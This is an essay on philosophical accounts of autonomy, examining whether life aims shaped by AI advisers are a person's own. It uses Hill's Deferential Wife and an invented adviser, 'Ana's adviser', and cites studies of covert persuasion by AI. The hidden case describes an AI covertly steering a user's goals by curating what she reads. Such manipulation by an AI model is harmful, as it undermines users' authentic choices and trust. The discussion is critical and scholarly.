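# Procedural and substantive accounts of autonomy applied to aims instilled by AI

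## What it means for an aim to be one's own

Autonomy is self-government. A person is autonomous when the motives and values she acts on are her own, not merely pressed on her by others. Immanuel Kant, who made the idea central to moral philosophy, held that an autonomous will gives itself the moral law, independently of the person's feelings and circumstances. Personal autonomy, which philosophers have discussed intensively since the 1970s, is broader. A person can have or lack it in any area of her life, moral or not, as John Christman explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003).

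Whether a person counts as autonomous affects how others may treat her choices. When a competent adult has chosen for herself, others normally have a reason not to override her choice for her own good, whereas parents routinely override the choices of young children. Christman therefore separates basic autonomy, which a plausible theory should grant to most adults who are neither seriously impaired nor living under oppression, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody reaches. He also divides the requirements for self-government into competence and authenticity. Competence includes rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity requires that what moves a person be her own, and it is much harder to define. It matters most for her aims, meaning the goals, projects and values that guide how she lives over time.

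### Aims that come partly from others

Early feminist writers distrusted autonomy because it seemed to idealize the self-made man and treat dependence on others as a defect. Later feminists tried to rescue the concept with relational accounts, which treat persons as formed by their relationships and social position. Natalie Stoljar surveys these accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. Annette Baier, whom Stoljar discusses, calls people "second persons", heirs to those who formed and cared for them.

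If persons are like that, social influence as such cannot destroy autonomy. Everyone's aims come partly from parents, teachers, friends and the surrounding culture, so if having an outside source disqualified an aim, nobody would have an aim of their own. A person could not remove this dependence by sifting the influences herself, because she also owes to others the abilities she would use to sift them. Jennifer Nedelsky argues that relationships, not isolation, enable people to be autonomous. An autonomous person need not be sociable, however. Jane Dryden, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, distinguishes the social sources of a person's values from a commitment to social life, and cites Marilyn Friedman's view that someone brought up in a family could autonomously become a hermit.

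Relational theorists disagree about how social conditions bear on autonomy. Some hold the causal view, that these conditions help or hinder a person in developing the skills autonomy requires, while others hold the constitutive view, that the conditions are part of what autonomy is. Laura Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women’s Autonomy*, illustrates the difference with egalitarian relationships. On the causal view, such relationships can help a woman learn to understand and act on her desires, but another woman might acquire the same skills without them. If egalitarian relationships are part of the definition of autonomy, the second woman cannot be autonomous, however skilled she is. Proceduralists, discussed next, mostly hold the causal view because they do not want the definition of autonomy to rule out a life of deference.

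Autonomy can also belong to a whole life or to a single part of it. Christman's example is an addicted smoker who governs her life in general but not this one habit, so she has global autonomy but lacks local autonomy with respect to smoking. A person can also have local autonomy without global autonomy. Diana Meyers argues that a girl whose upbringing taught her to value marriage over a career may make particular decisions very capably and yet never have seriously considered the major alternatives for her life. Whether a particular aim is a person's own is a local question, although the answer may matter a great deal for the rest of her life.

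### Procedural and substantive accounts

A woman who is sane, well informed and under no threat might aim to put her husband's career before everything else.

Procedural accounts are content-neutral, meaning that they place no restriction on what an autonomous person may value. An aim is autonomous if the person formed or endorsed it in the right way. Harry Frankfurt's version requires that she identify wholeheartedly with the desires she acts on, while Christman's concerns how those desires developed. A proceduralist would ask how the woman came to put her husband's career first, and whether she endorses that aim when she thinks it over.

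A weak substantive account also requires value-laden capacities or attitudes, but it doesn't directly restrict which aims can be autonomous. The usual example is self-respect, and another is trust in one's own judgment. A proponent would ask whether the woman still regards herself as a person of equal worth when she puts her husband's career first.

On a strong substantive account, some aims cannot be autonomous because of their content. The standard examples are aims to be enslaved or subservient. Defenders of this account would ask whether a self-governing person could aim to put a husband's career before everything else.

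The distinctions between these positions are not sharp. Meyers defends a procedural account but thinks that a person without self-respect cannot exercise the skills it requires, so critics have wondered whether her account is value-neutral. Susan Wolf holds that a responsible agent must be able to tell right from wrong. Dryden classes this as a strong substantive view, but Stoljar does not. Stoljar's classification seems better, because Wolf's condition requires an ability and does not restrict the person's aims. Someone who can recognise the right standards may still choose against them.

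Proceduralists worry that substantive theorists confuse governing oneself with being governed by correct values. People can run their own lives badly, and a woman who takes up a traditional role may do so with full understanding. Substantive theorists reply that a test that ignores what people want will count them as autonomous even when oppression has taught them to want their own subordination. Stoljar calls the judgment that such preferences cannot be autonomous the "feminist intuition." Neither side can settle the matter by definition, so most of the argument has been about cases.

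### The Deferential Wife

Thomas Hill introduced the Deferential Wife in 1973, in *Servility and self-respect*. She dresses to her husband's taste, invites the people he wants to see, and willingly moves to another city for his job, giving her own friendships little weight. She doesn't do this in exchange for his giving way on other matters. She seldom forms interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She is happy, and proud to serve him. Hill considered her deference a moral failing, a lack of self-respect.

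In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Michael Garnett adds the stipulations, which he admits are unrealistic, that nobody threatens the woman and that she does not defer merely because her other options are worse. Without outside pressure, whatever oppresses her must lie in the values she has come to hold. She has an internalized oppressive norm, which is a norm that subordinates a group and that a member of the group has come to accept as her own standard.

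She looks autonomous on Frankfurt's account. Andrea Westlund observes that she shows strikingly little ambivalence. Susan Babbitt disagrees, arguing that habitual servility defines this woman's sense of self and that the concept of autonomy does not apply to such a self.

Garnett explains the stalemate with a dilemma. Suppose autonomy means government by the self. Human psychology is plastic enough that the wife's deference can be part of her true self, something she values, has reflected on and thinks justified. In that case, she is governing herself when she defers. Suppose instead that she lacks autonomy because her values are false, whether or not they belong to her true self. Then someone has to explain why holding false values is a failure of self-government rather than some other misfortune, because being able to see what is valuable and governing oneself could be two different goods.

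Garnett's own solution is to examine what deference consists in. The wife treats her husband's wanting something as a weighty reason to do it, whatever it is. A robber's victim treats the robber's demands the same way, though because of a threat. Following a doctor's advice is different, because the patient relies on the doctor's judgment about her health, not on what the doctor wants. If she learned that her doctor secretly wished her harm, she would take the medicine he judged best for her condition, not the one he wanted her to take. Garnett concludes that a woman can autonomously choose a deferential life, but that the life she chooses is still less autonomous. This explains people's mixed reactions to the case. It also lets him answer yes to the narrower question of whether the choice to defer is hers.

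### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster takes his example from a fable in which a fox finds that he cannot reach some grapes and decides that he does not want them after all. The fox has an adaptive preference, meaning one that has adjusted to bad or restricted options. Elster describes the adjustment as a blind process that happens without the person's awareness and relieves the discomfort of wanting what is out of reach. The fox's preference changed without his learning anything about the grapes, as he would have if he had tasted them and disliked them.

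Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman in India who stayed for years with a violent husband. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum, like Amartya Sen, attributes such preferences to lifelong habituation, which is slower than the fox's change of heart and need not begin with a thwarted wish.

Elster thinks that the kind of adaptation he describes undermines autonomy. Ben Colburn, in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees but finds Elster's explanation incomplete, and argues that the problem is covert influence. On Colburn's account, the fox cannot be aware of the true explanation of his preference, so he has not decided on it for himself. Colburn uses the same idea to separate adaptation from character planning, in which someone deliberately trains herself to want what she can have. Donald Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*,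 replies that Colburn has not shown anything to be wrong with preferences formed covertly. The reply has some force, because many ordinary tastes and convictions grow without anyone noticing how. But Colburn's condition covers only influences that a person could not have noticed however hard she looked, and it is less obvious that ordinary tastes depend on those.

Friedman resists the conclusion on different grounds. If a woman stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage, and those beliefs are what she really cares about, Friedman counts her preference as autonomous. Friedman concedes that reflection under such conditions is a less reliable guide to what a person cares about. Veltman and Piper (2014), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender*, treat preferences formed under oppression as formidable potential counterexamples to purely procedural accounts, because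 on those accounts sincere endorsement is enough to make a preference autonomous.

### The Pirzadi women

Uma Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, doubts that outsiders describe such women correctly. Her example is the women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India, who live in relative seclusion at home and veil in public. Their families look after the shrine of the saint Nizamuddin Auliya near Old Delhi, according to The Daily Star's *Trapped in the darkness of purdah*, a review of Patricia Jeffery's study of them.

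The Pirzadi women fit neither of the two stereotypes that Narayan thinks Western discussions tend to imagine, the "prisoner of patriarchy", who veils only because others force her to, and the "dupe of patriarchy", who believes in every part of the practice. They complain that the veil makes them faint in hot weather and trip into drains, and they joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has deprived them of schooling, and call themselves frogs in a well. But they also regard veiling as a mark of modesty and of their standing among Muslim women, and many would feel exposed without it. Some have noticed that a woman in a burqa can slip off to the cinema and walk past her husband in the street unrecognised.

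Narayan thinks the Pirzadi women are choosing a bundle, wanting only some of what it contains but lacking the power to choose its parts separately. She proposes a minimal test, under which a choice is autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment or outright coercion. The women's choices meet this test even when veiling is the only option they find morally acceptable.

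The Deferential Wife presumably passes Narayan's thin test too, and other theorists object to that result. Stoljar grants that a thin test may suit Narayan's purpose, which is to limit what the state may do to people in the name of their autonomy. But oppressive norms seldom work by coercion or by impairing anyone's mind, so a test for only those two things will miss the norms' other effects. It is also unclear how closely the Pirzadi case resembles the other two. The Pirzadi women can see and list the costs of veiling, while the fox cannot do this for his preference and the Deferential Wife shows no sign of doing it for hers.

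Marina Oshana would judge the autonomy of all such women by their actual control over their lives, not by their aims. Her view is therefore not about whether an aim is a person's own.

### Similar routes, different aims

Garnett remarks in passing that people can acquire deferential values through the same education and socialization that give them their fundamental values. Parents may use the same mixture of example, praise and repetition to teach a daughter that a good wife defers to her husband and a son that a decent man keeps his promises.

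Good advice from an AI system could shape a person's aims in much the same way. Imagine a lonely man who talks to an AI system every evening for a year. It encourages him to teach adults to read, he comes to trust it, and in time he cares about the teaching more than anything else. He now has an AI-shaped aim, meaning one that he would not have held, or not in that form, without the influence of an AI system. The aim is worthwhile, and he endorses it without reservation, much as the Deferential Wife endorses hers.

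A proceduralist may be willing to count both aims as the person's own, but then has to explain away the widespread sense that something is wrong in the wife's case. A philosopher who denies that the wife's aim is her own has a different problem. If the objection is to how she acquired it, because the influence went unnoticed or she never questioned the people she trusted, then it may well apply to the teacher's aim too. If the objection is to the aim's content, the teacher's aim is unaffected, but only because teaching people to read is better than servility, and that seems to concern the worth of the two aims more than whose they are. It is therefore an open question whether anyone can deny that the wife's aim is hers, grant that the teacher's is his, and still be talking about autonomy.

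## Describing an AI-shaped aim so that it can be judged

The lonely man's story lacks the detail needed to settle whose aim the teaching is. It leaves out whether the AI system ever suggested anything else, whether he noticed that it was encouraging him, and whether he could lose interest in teaching without losing his evening company. Each account of autonomy depends on some of these details and not on others. A fair comparison has to specify them all before applying any test. Otherwise, two people who disagree about the verdict may be imagining different stories.

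### Five facts to settle first

The content of an aim is what it is an aim for, and a person's daily activity doesn't always reveal it. Two women may do the same work restoring a marsh, one because she cares about marshes and the other because her AI adviser told her to. If the adviser changed its recommendation, only the second woman would stop.

The route is how the person came to have the aim, which might be through argument, repeated praise, a narrowed view of the options, or surgery. Calling an aim AI-shaped doesn't specify the route, since an AI system could make the difference to whether someone adopts an aim just by reading out a job advertisement.

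What the person knew about how the AI shaped her aim is a separate matter. She may know that she is talking to a machine but not that it favours one outcome, or she may know both and still change her mind.

It also matters whether she could drop the aim if she saw reasons against it, because an aim she would keep whatever the reasons against it looks like a compulsion. But being unable to drop an aim does not settle whose it is. Most parents could not stop caring about their children, and few people would conclude that the caring isn't theirs.

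The last part of the description is what the AI was trying to do, which can mean the result that developers trained or instructed the system to produce, whether or not the system has intentions. A system built to inform people about volunteering and one built to recruit volunteers might produce the same sentence, but they would behave differently once the listener lost interest.

### Ana and her adviser

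Ana has inherited enough money that she does not need to work. She is healthy and well informed, and she has talked to an AI adviser most days for a year. Her money, like Garnett's stipulations about the Deferential Wife, rules out the explanation that she took up an aim because her other options were worse. In all five cases, the developers built the adviser to help her live well, and it has nothing to sell.

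In the open case, Ana asks what she might do with the next twenty years. The adviser suggests restoring a damaged estuary near her home and gives its reasons: she likes working outdoors, she studied biology, and the fish nurseries there are failing. It also describes several alternatives, including taking up the cello seriously, and warns her that restoration is slow, cold work. She visits the estuary, argues with the adviser for some weeks, and takes up the project. If she tired of it, the adviser would help her look for something else.

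In the hidden case, the adviser chooses the estuary for Ana before she has thought about it, but never recommends it. It fills her morning reading with tidal wetlands, responds warmly when she mentions birds and blandly when she mentions the cello, and leaves out articles that might have interested her in something else. Every article it shows her is accurate. After some months, she announces that she has found her calling. She could drop the aim, but the adviser keeps arranging things so that she rarely thinks of doing so.

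In the implanted case, a procedure directed by the adviser alters Ana's brain overnight, and she wakes up caring about the estuary. She has heard nothing in its favour. Her memories and abilities are intact, and she doesn't know what happened, though she could find out. The new aim is no harder to drop than an ordinary one, so that the case isn't about compulsion.

In the deference case, Ana's aim is to want whatever the adviser recommends. This spring it recommends restoring the estuary, so she wants to do that. If it recommended the cello in the autumn, she would want that. She adopted this policy knowingly, after noticing that the adviser's suggestions worked out better than her own ideas. She could abandon it, but only by relying on her own judgment, which she is out of the habit of doing. The adviser does not decline this authority, though it did not seek it.

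In the inherited-norm case, the adviser talks to Ana as frankly as in the open case. But its developers trained it on a large body of human writing in which wives' plans routinely give way to their husbands', and it learned to treat that pattern as a standard of good advice. When Ana describes a clash between her own plans and her husband's career, it dwells on what he stands to lose and praises women who adapted. It would have advised her husband differently. Neither Ana nor anyone at the company has noticed the slant. She comes to aim at supporting his career ahead of any project of her own, and thinks this is what a good wife does.

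In the open, hidden and implanted cases, Ana ends up wanting to restore an estuary. So anyone who judges these cases differently from one another must be relying on how she acquired that aim, or on what she knew about how she acquired it. The inherited-norm case is closest to the open case in how Ana acquires her aim, so comparing the two is a better way to test whether an aim's content matters. The match is imperfect because the adviser's slant affects which reasons Ana hears. The deference case is unusual because Ana's aim refers to the adviser, and so determines in advance how she will acquire all her other aims.

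### Steering that people do not notice

The implanted case remains a thought experiment, but the hidden case has partial counterparts in research on writing tools. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two online experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran with 2,582 people. In one, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second group received suggestions from the language model GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. Each suggestion was about 24 words long, and writers could accept it by pressing the tab key. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing.

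On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect. Attitudes also shifted among the writers who saw suggestions but accepted none of them, about 30% of those shown suggestions.

In the other experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who received slanted suggestions, this time from GPT-4, moved away from their earlier positions, and the control group did not. Roughly three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them afterwards reduced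 the shift.

Two of these results bear on how to describe Ana. The same arguments changed people's attitudes more as endings to their own sentences than as a list, so the arguments alone cannot explain the whole effect. The researchers do not know what explains the rest. People may have adjusted their attitudes to match what they had written, inferred their attitudes from it, or found the slanted arguments easier to recall. Since warnings made no difference, telling Ana in the hidden case that her adviser favours the estuary would not be enough to turn hers into the open case, because the influence might work just as before even though she knew more.

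Visible text can steer people too. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people viewed mock search results pages, some with an AI-written summary that took a side on a public issue. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to that side than people who saw none. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than summaries in the middle, but placement did not have this effect on intentions or policy support. Where a summary appears on a page is not a reason to believe it, so the effect of placement resembles that of the hidden adviser's choice of morning reading.

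A critic could object that every adviser selects, since even the open adviser picked a handful of alternatives out of thousands. The same objection comes up in the debate about nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that alter what people do without removing any option. Cass Sunstein defends nudging partly by arguing that every choice has to be presented in some way. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, rejects this argument and fears that AI systems that nudge would give people an "autocomplete for life". He points out that many different wordings of a choice lead to roughly the same results, and that a presentation nobody designed is not choice architecture in any useful sense, just as an old town that grew up gradually is not a feat of urban planning.

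Koralus's reply helps distinguish Ana's cases. The open adviser selected alternatives to inform her and would have helped just as readily with the cello. The hidden adviser selected articles to bring her to the estuary. The advisers differed in what they were trying to do, which a record of one morning's conversation might not reveal.

### Advice that people ask for

Many people ask AI systems for personal advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Among those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% reported following its advice, though the advice did not improve their well-being. Someone who acts on career advice comes closer to taking up an aim than someone who rates a policy on a scale. But the 75% figure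 does not separate people who found the reasons convincing from people who just did what GPT-4o suggested.

Landes, Francis and Everett make that distinction in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. They hold that accepting advice because its reasons are convincing can help a person grow morally, whereas deferring can prevent growth or even reverse it. Their participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, yet found the models just as persuasive about everyday moral dilemmas. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) add in *Tailored to you* that few people in the same research adopted the AI's moral advice when it was badly justified. So reasons had some influence on whether people took the advice, as they do in Ana's open case. Still, a person can reject badly justified advice without thinking very hard about the other advice they get.

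Akbulut and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 992 people discussed relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some models had summaries of earlier conversations, some had a summary of the participant's questionnaire answers, and some had no personal information. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it had information about them. The researchers also found that seeking advice from AI can affect how willing people say they are to seek it from other people. This matters for Ana, whose friends are her most likely source of a second opinion about the estuary.

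The best evidence about handing over judgment comes from ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. The researchers filtered out irrelevant conversations and had a language model rate the rest for "disempowerment potential", which includes the potential to distort a person's value judgments. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one severity level of a human rater's. At the lowest level for value judgments, the AI helps a person clarify her own values and offers several perspectives, much as Ana's open adviser does. At the highest, the person systematically hands her moral judgment over to the AI, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance."

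Anthropic, which employs two of the study's authors, reports that severe potential of this kind appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%. Users themselves typically asked for the verdicts, with questions like "am I wrong", and rarely pushed back. A few addressed the AI as "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. These users resemble Ana in the deference case, except that she checked her adviser's record before deciding to rely on the adviser.

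Sharma and colleagues did not detect anyone whose value judgments had actually become distorted. They warn against treating this as reassurance, because their method could detect only people who voiced some recognition of the harm in the same conversation. It would miss Ana in all five cases, since she is content with her aim in each.

Deference of this sort can arise without anyone designing a system to attract it. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores candidate answers during training, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. The developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but picking the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. Feedback data also suggest that disempowerment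 potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the researchers cannot say why.

Their definition of disempowerment is hard to apply to Ana's case. They count a value judgment as distorted when it is inauthentic to the person's own values, and they think that an AI that substitutes its values for the user's risks disempowering her even if it means well. This works when a conversation pulls a person's judgment away from values that haven't changed, but an AI-shaped aim may change the values themselves. If the standard is what Ana valued before she met the adviser, any deep change of heart could look like a distortion, including one she reached by argument. Using her current values instead doesn't solve the problem, because even the implanted aim may fit them perfectly.

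### Norms absorbed from training data

Researchers widely agree that AI systems pick up slants from human writing, which is the first step of the inherited-norm case. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* cites gender-biased hiring recommendations as an example of AI systems expressing social stereotypes from their training data. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) uses gender-biased statements from Google's Spanish autocomplete, such as "Men suppress their feelings", alongside neutral statements written by people, such as "Women tend to hold fewer positions of power".

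Neither sentence is a norm. A system can repeat a stereotype about how women behave without advising any woman to conform to it, and it can report that women hold less power without endorsing that. Ana's adviser goes further by treating the common pattern as a standard for her. Hiring recommendations are closer to this because they turn a stereotype into a judgment about what someone should do, though they address the employer rather than the woman.

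Some evidence also suggests that a biased system can pass its bias on to people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and working with it made their own judgments more biased. However, judging faces is very different from judging what a wife owes her husband.

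Correcting the slant may also be hard. In a hiring experiment, people wrote evaluations of a female candidate with AI suggestions that gave her stereotypically male traits. They rated her as more competent but were less willing to work with her. The University of Chicago links this to a familiar "backlash" against women who come across as assertive or ambitious. An adviser that urged Ana to put her own plans first might therefore expose her to a backlash that her husband would not face. None of these studies followed a woman who took gendered advice from an AI system and built her life around it, so the last step of the inherited-norm case, from slanted advice to a settled aim, is still conjecture.

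### From an opinion to an aim

Pursuing a life aim means giving up other things one might have done and persisting through boredom, setbacks and other people's doubts. A change of opinion in an experiment is not yet a change of life aim. Someone whose opinion on fracking moves half a point on a scale has not committed to doing anything.

Of the experiments, the preregistered study reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) comes closest to measuring values themselves. In it, 200 Americans reported how they ranked their values. Those who talked with a language model shifted towards a "personal focus", which covers openness to change and self-enhancement, compared with people who received AI material without a conversation. The shift was temporary. The paper suggests that a short interaction may alter which values are active while someone deliberates without altering her lasting order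 of priorities. If so, a single conversation might change a decision without changing her lasting values. But some decisions are hard to reverse, and a woman who signs a ten-year lease on an estuary during a brief shift in her priorities may come to care about it afterwards.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat human autonomy as at risk from general-purpose AI. Like Christman, they tie autonomy to authenticity and competence, but they add agency, the opportunity and freedom to carry out one's choices. They contrast authentic motives with those that result from manipulation or deception. Much of their evidence concerns the erosion of competence. They also cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. For these users, dropping an AI-shaped aim could feel like letting the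 chatbot down.

Bengio and colleagues' description of authenticity fits Ana's hidden case well, because manipulation is a reasonable name for what that adviser does. It fits the inherited-norm case less well, since nobody there sets out to manipulate or deceive her. Bengio and colleagues add that biased information can threaten authenticity by distorting how people form beliefs and values. That would cover the adviser in the inherited-norm case, if someone can say which influences on a person's values are distortions.

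They acknowledge that researchers have measured little so far. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI, they seldom get access to data from real use, and few studies have followed people for long. To show that AI had changed someone's life aims, researchers would need to compare people who had advisers like Ana's with similar people who did not, and follow both groups for years.

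### The intercepted self

Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, argue that generative AI can intervene in how a self forms, as well as in what an already formed self decides. On their relational view, a self is a continuing process made up of a person's dealings with other people, places and tools, and preferences develop through this process rather than existing from the start. An AI system "intercepts" the process when it anticipates what a person was about to do or want and acts on it before she does.

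They look for interception in three areas of life. The first is the work a person produces, where a few prompts now replace many small choices that used to express her habits and outlook. The second is the context in which she acts. An assistant that answers her messages and plans her day helps create the situations she responds to. Because behaviour can form preferences as well as express them, she may come to like what the assistant arranged. The third is her relation to herself. A companion chatbot that predicts or elicits a desire before she has felt it helps form that desire, and might give her desires that her own relationships would never have produced.

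Schiller and colleagues see two ways this could go wrong. A system rewarded for accurate prediction might feed a person's existing preferences back to her until they become fixed, which they call the "essentialist self 2.0". She would then find it harder to notice that she wanted something different. A system rewarded for engagement might instead exploit the fact that people change, and keep steering her towards whatever holds her attention. Ana's adviser has no such commercial purpose, but her preferences could still become fixed. In the hidden case she is free to drop the estuary, but that freedom is worth less if she never thinks of doing so.

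Schiller and colleagues also apply Frankfurt's idea that a person owns a desire when she endorses it from a higher-order point of view. They ask whether a person can still fully own what she does if an assistant has supplied an accurately predicted plan of action. Prediction alone seems harmless. An old friend might have guessed years ago that Ana would end up wading in an estuary, and that would not make the aim any less hers. The worry is stronger when the system acts on its prediction and so helps to make it true. Schiller and colleagues acknowledge that public relations firms have long tried to do this, but they think AI differs because it can tailor its efforts to one person and keep refining them without human labour.

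Their relational starting point makes it harder to say what is wrong with interception, because on that view an AI adviser's role in forming Ana's desire doesn't count against the desire, just as a parent's or teacher's role wouldn't. Schiller and colleagues ask what would make it legitimate to alter someone's preferences but leave the question open, and procedural accounts offer an answer.

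## Testing how the aim was formed

A proceduralist can grant that the adviser did much to form Ana's desire and still call it hers. Whether it is hers depends on how the adviser took part, and proceduralists disagree about which facts settle that. Frankfurt considers only Ana's present attitude to the estuary. Christman also considers how she came to have it, and Westlund considers whether she is prepared to answer for it. None of them thinks the answer depends on whether restoring estuaries is worth doing.

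### Why feminists took up content-neutral tests

Feminists who distrusted the ideal of the self-made man had good reason to want a test of autonomy that favours no particular way of life. Stoljar explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, on such a content-neutral test, a woman who wants to spend her life looking after relatives can be as autonomous as one who wants to live alone, and so can someone who keeps or leaves the religion of her childhood. Meyers objects that value-laden accounts "homogenize" people whose race, class and gender have given them different ideas of a good life. She applies this even to genital cutting, where some women conclude that marriage, children or the cohesion of their culture matters more to them than bodily integrity. Meyers thinks philosophers would need far more consensus than they have to say that no such woman ever chooses autonomously.

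There is also a practical worry that if a choice is judged non-autonomous because of its content, other people gain a reason to interfere with it. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, points out that Oshana accepts this consequence and thinks that strong paternalism is sometimes necessary to protect a person's autonomy from her own conduct. A proceduralist can call the same conduct foolish or wrong without denying that the person chose it for herself.

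### Identifying with an aim

Frankfurt sorts desires into levels. Ana's desire to go to the estuary this morning is a first-order desire. Her desire to act on it, rather than on her desire to stay in bed, is a second-order one. On Frankfurt's account, an aim is her own if she identifies with it wholeheartedly, meaning she wants it to move her to act and has no serious reservations about it. A smoker who wishes his craving would go away does not identify with it. Frankfurt's test does not depend on how a person came to have a desire.

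Christman discusses two familiar problems with this approach in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The first is what "identifying" with a desire means. It could mean just acknowledging that one has the desire, but then an addict identifies with his craving. It could instead mean approving of the desire, but then a person would have to disown every trait she would rather change. The second problem is a regress. Someone may have manipulated Ana's second-order desires too, and if she checks those against third-order desires, the same question arises about them. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, reads Frankfurt's strong language about wholeheartedness as an attempt to stop this regress. The idea is presumably that someone with no reservations has no reason to appeal to higher-order desires.

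Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, also begins with identification, but he adds a constraint on the process of identifying, which he calls procedural independence. Nothing may have influenced the process so as to make it "in some way alien to the individual", as quoted in Vice (1999), *Personal Autonomy*. Brainwashing would clearly violate this condition and ordinary persuasion would not, but the condition is little help in judging cases between the two. It also allows people to depend heavily on others. Ana could meet it while living by someone else's instructions, as long as she came to accept the arrangement without such alien influence.

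Dworkin later dropped the requirement that a person actually identify with her motives and required instead the capacity to ask whether she does, arguing that manipulators attack this capacity and not just particular identifications. Vice objects that a person could have the capacity all her life, never use it, and still count as autonomous. That is a serious problem for an account of autonomous lives, but the capacity seems worth checking when assessing a single aim. Ana need not have examined all her motives, but it would matter if the adviser had made it harder for her to examine this one.

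Friedman's test is reflective endorsement. On reflection, Ana might commit herself to the estuary wholeheartedly or half-heartedly, or she might reject it. Her reflection can include feelings and need not be deliberate or even conscious, but manipulation and deception must not impede it. If she endorses an aim and it expresses what she most deeply cares about, it meets the threshold for autonomy, whatever its content. Friedman recognises degrees of autonomy above the threshold. People reflect with more or less sophistication, depending on their upbringing and education, and a woman who endorses a subservient role is less autonomous than one who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. This last difference, as Walsh observes, depends on the substance of the choice, so Friedman's account is content-neutral only at the threshold.

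Meyers looks for skills instead of an act of endorsement. Autonomous people are good at discovering what they are like, deciding what they want to be like, and directing their lives accordingly. The authentic self is whatever keeps emerging as they use these skills. Upbringing may train the skills unevenly. Meyers thinks Western girls learn an emotional receptiveness that helps self-discovery but hinders self-definition and self-direction, while boys tend to have the opposite difficulty. She also warns that a self that functions smoothly may still need a "drastic overhaul". She recommends education programmes about genital cutting that invite women to imagine the lives of others who share their religion but not their culture. An AI adviser could similarly ask Ana to picture lives very unlike her own.

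### Accepting how the aim came about

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman looks for a way to tell which values are a person's own even though other people helped to form them. He proposes that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if three conditions hold. First, she did not resist the desire's development while attending to the process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception. *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993) extends the test from desires to values, character traits and other psychological states, so it can cover an aim like Ana's, which includes all of these.

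The 2009 version, which Quante quotes in full, applies to a person's basic values and commitments and has five conditions. Two concern competence, requiring that the person can form effective intentions based on the commitment and has a general capacity to reflect critically on what moves her. The other three concern what would happen if she reflected on the commitment at length, in a variety of conditions, with an adequate description of how she came to have it. She must not then be alienated from it, in the sense of feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life, and no distorting factor may constrain her reflection. Christman offers the five conditions together as sufficient for autonomy.

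The two versions can give different results. A boy whose parents make him practise the violin may resist becoming attached to it, but be thankful for that attachment at thirty. His love of the violin fails the 1991 test because he resisted its development, but passes the 2009 test if he knows what his parents did and is at peace with it.

Quante finds Christman unclear about how much discomfort counts as alienation. If any reservation counts, the test is as demanding as the requirement of wholehearted identification that Christman wanted to relax. If only deep alienation counts, meaning that the person vehemently repudiates the trait, the test is easy to pass. Quante thinks the second reading is closer to Christman's intention but makes the test too weak. Most of Ana's likely reactions to the truth about a secretive adviser would be milder than vehement repudiation; she might, for example,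 feel irritated for a week and then go back to planting eelgrass.

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, noticed that the 1991 test requires a person to be rational only when reflecting on how the desire developed. Someone who acquired a desire sensibly might since have lost the ability to think sensibly about it. Christman replied in correspondence that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present as well. Mele's own historical condition, set out in a later book, *Autonomous Agents*, is roughly that an attitude is not a person's own if someone instilled it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life and left her practically unable to shed it, unless she arranged this herself.

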